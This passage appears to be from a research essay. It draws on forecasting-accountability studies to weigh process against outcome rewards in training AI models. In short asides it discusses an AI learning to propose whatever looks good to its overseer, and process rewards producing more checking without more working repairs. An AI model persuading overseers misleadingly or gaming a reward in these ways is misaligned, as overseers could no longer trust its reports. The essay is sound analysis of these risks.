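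The middle term measures miscalibration, and the last measures discrimination, which improves the score. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.21, as before. Another forecaster sorts the events into two equal groups, which happen 90% and 50% of the time, but gives forecasts of 100% and 60%. This forecaster is overconfident by 10 percentage points in both groups but still gets a better score, 0.21 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.18.

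*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 1,850 people forecast political and economic events for ten months. The researchers gave everyone the same training in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

Half of the process score came from four behaviors that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written justifications. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated the justifications for usefulness and sound method.

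| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a justification that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are double what the earlier formula would give. The process group followed the recommended practices more diligently but forecast less accurately. For individual forecasters the gap was much smaller, about 0.02, and it didn't appear on a second measure of accuracy. The results don't separate calibration from discrimination, so they don't contradict the finding by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates.

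The process group's justifications were more persuasive, and the extra persuasion wasn't misleading. When readers updated their forecasts, the forecasts improved 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the justification. So this doesn't seem to be the problem Byrnes worries about, in which an AI learns to propose whatever looks good to its overseer.

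The process group's lower accuracy is also limited evidence against process feedback. The group's scores arrived once a month and covered all their work, so they didn't show which decisions had been good. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have changed the result. Four behaviors that accompany accuracy are also only a rough guide to good forecasting, for the same reason that reading time is only a rough guide to learning from a hint.

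### Stable and changing tasks

Chang and colleagues think the difference from the laboratory studies comes from the environment. In a stable task, established good practice usually gets good results. When conditions change, the practice may stop working, and people accountable for results have more reason to notice and try something else. The timing fits this explanation, because individual forecasters in the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on early questions, and the accuracy group did better on later ones.

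The experiment didn't vary how stable the environment was, so the explanation rests on comparing a forecasting tournament with laboratory tasks that differ from it in many other ways. Task complexity may matter as well. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that accountability for process improved judgments in fairly simple tasks, but not in tasks where people had to consider how several cues combined.

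More randomness doesn't always favor accountability for results, either. According to *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation on the same subject, holding people accountable generally didn't improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse. When outcomes depend mostly on luck, people can learn little from them. Training an agent has the same problem when nearly every rollout fails regardless of what the agent does.

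### How control might become a skill

The 12-second hint readers kept their habit after the feedback stopped. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026), a cognitive science dissertation, offers a theory of how people acquire such habits. The theory takes an established account of how people learn skills such as driving and extends it to how they learn to monitor and control their thinking.

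In the declarative stage, a learner knows a strategy as a fact and has to recall it deliberately. In the associative stage, practice turns it into "production rules", which pair a condition with an action. A geometry student's rule might be "if a new hint appears, then read it before doing anything else". By the automatic stage, the rule runs quickly and with little effort. Conway-Smith calls this process proceduralization.

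The theory could explain why the Help Tutor's effects didn't carry over to the paper tests. Students may have learned rules whose conditions included features of the software, and those rules wouldn't apply on paper. But this is an explanation after the fact, and neither the Help Tutor nor the spider game tested the dissertation's predictions or computer models. Conway-Smith also reserves "metacognitive control" for regulating one's thinking as a goal in itself. Planning the spider's route to win money would count as ordinary cognitive control, so it's doubtful that the theory applies to it.

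In this account, skill also requires flexibility, which distinguishes it from rigid habit. By that standard, the people who kept checking final destinations first after this stopped helping had learned something closer to a habit.

Conway-Smith argues that AI systems don't have metacognitive processes unless someone explicitly engineers them. That claim seems too strong, given that DeepSeek-R1 began checking its own work when its training mainly rewarded correct answers.

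### What carries over to training a model

Some of the benefit of process accountability may come from how the experimenters treated people, since people respond to being judged as well as to what the judgment contains. Patil and colleagues point out that participants who were accountable for their process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while those accountable for results sometimes got only a cash bonus. Even small changes in wording may matter, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain".

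Pressure to justify a decision can also make people use too much information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable people used a wider range of evidence, which helped when it was relevant but weakened their predictions when it wasn't. The effect isn't dependable, as another paper's title states: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

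A reward has no comparable social meaning for a model in training. It changes the model's parameters directly, whether or not the model represents that it is being judged. A prompt telling the model that someone will review its method would be closer to accountability. The size and direction of the accountability effects are therefore little help in predicting what a process reward will do.

The spider-game calculation carries over much better, because the value of looking at one more location depends on the rewards and the evidence, not on who is playing. A developer who can compute that value can use it to score a model, as Sin and colleagues did. The speed at which people learned from the scores is less relevant, because they could infer a general rule from a message after seeing it a few times.

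The Help Tutor's failure to improve geometry learning is partly relevant to AI agents. Low motivation may have no counterpart in a model, but other factors that influence both behavior and success do. If stronger models both verify their work more often and solve more tasks, verification will correlate with success across models even where it contributes nothing. Rewarding it could then produce more checking without more working repairs. A developer can find out only by measuring task success separately from the rewarded behavior.

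One version of Chang and colleagues' argument about changing environments doesn't depend on psychology. A rule such as "run the full test suite after every edit" may be sensible for a small library and wasteful for a project whose tests take six hours. A fixed process reward would keep reinforcing the rule, while an outcome reward with a time penalty would eventually reinforce something else. But the model can adapt this way only while training continues. Forecasters in the process group were better placed than a model trained only on a process reward, because they learned how every question turned out even though their scores didn't depend on the outcomes.
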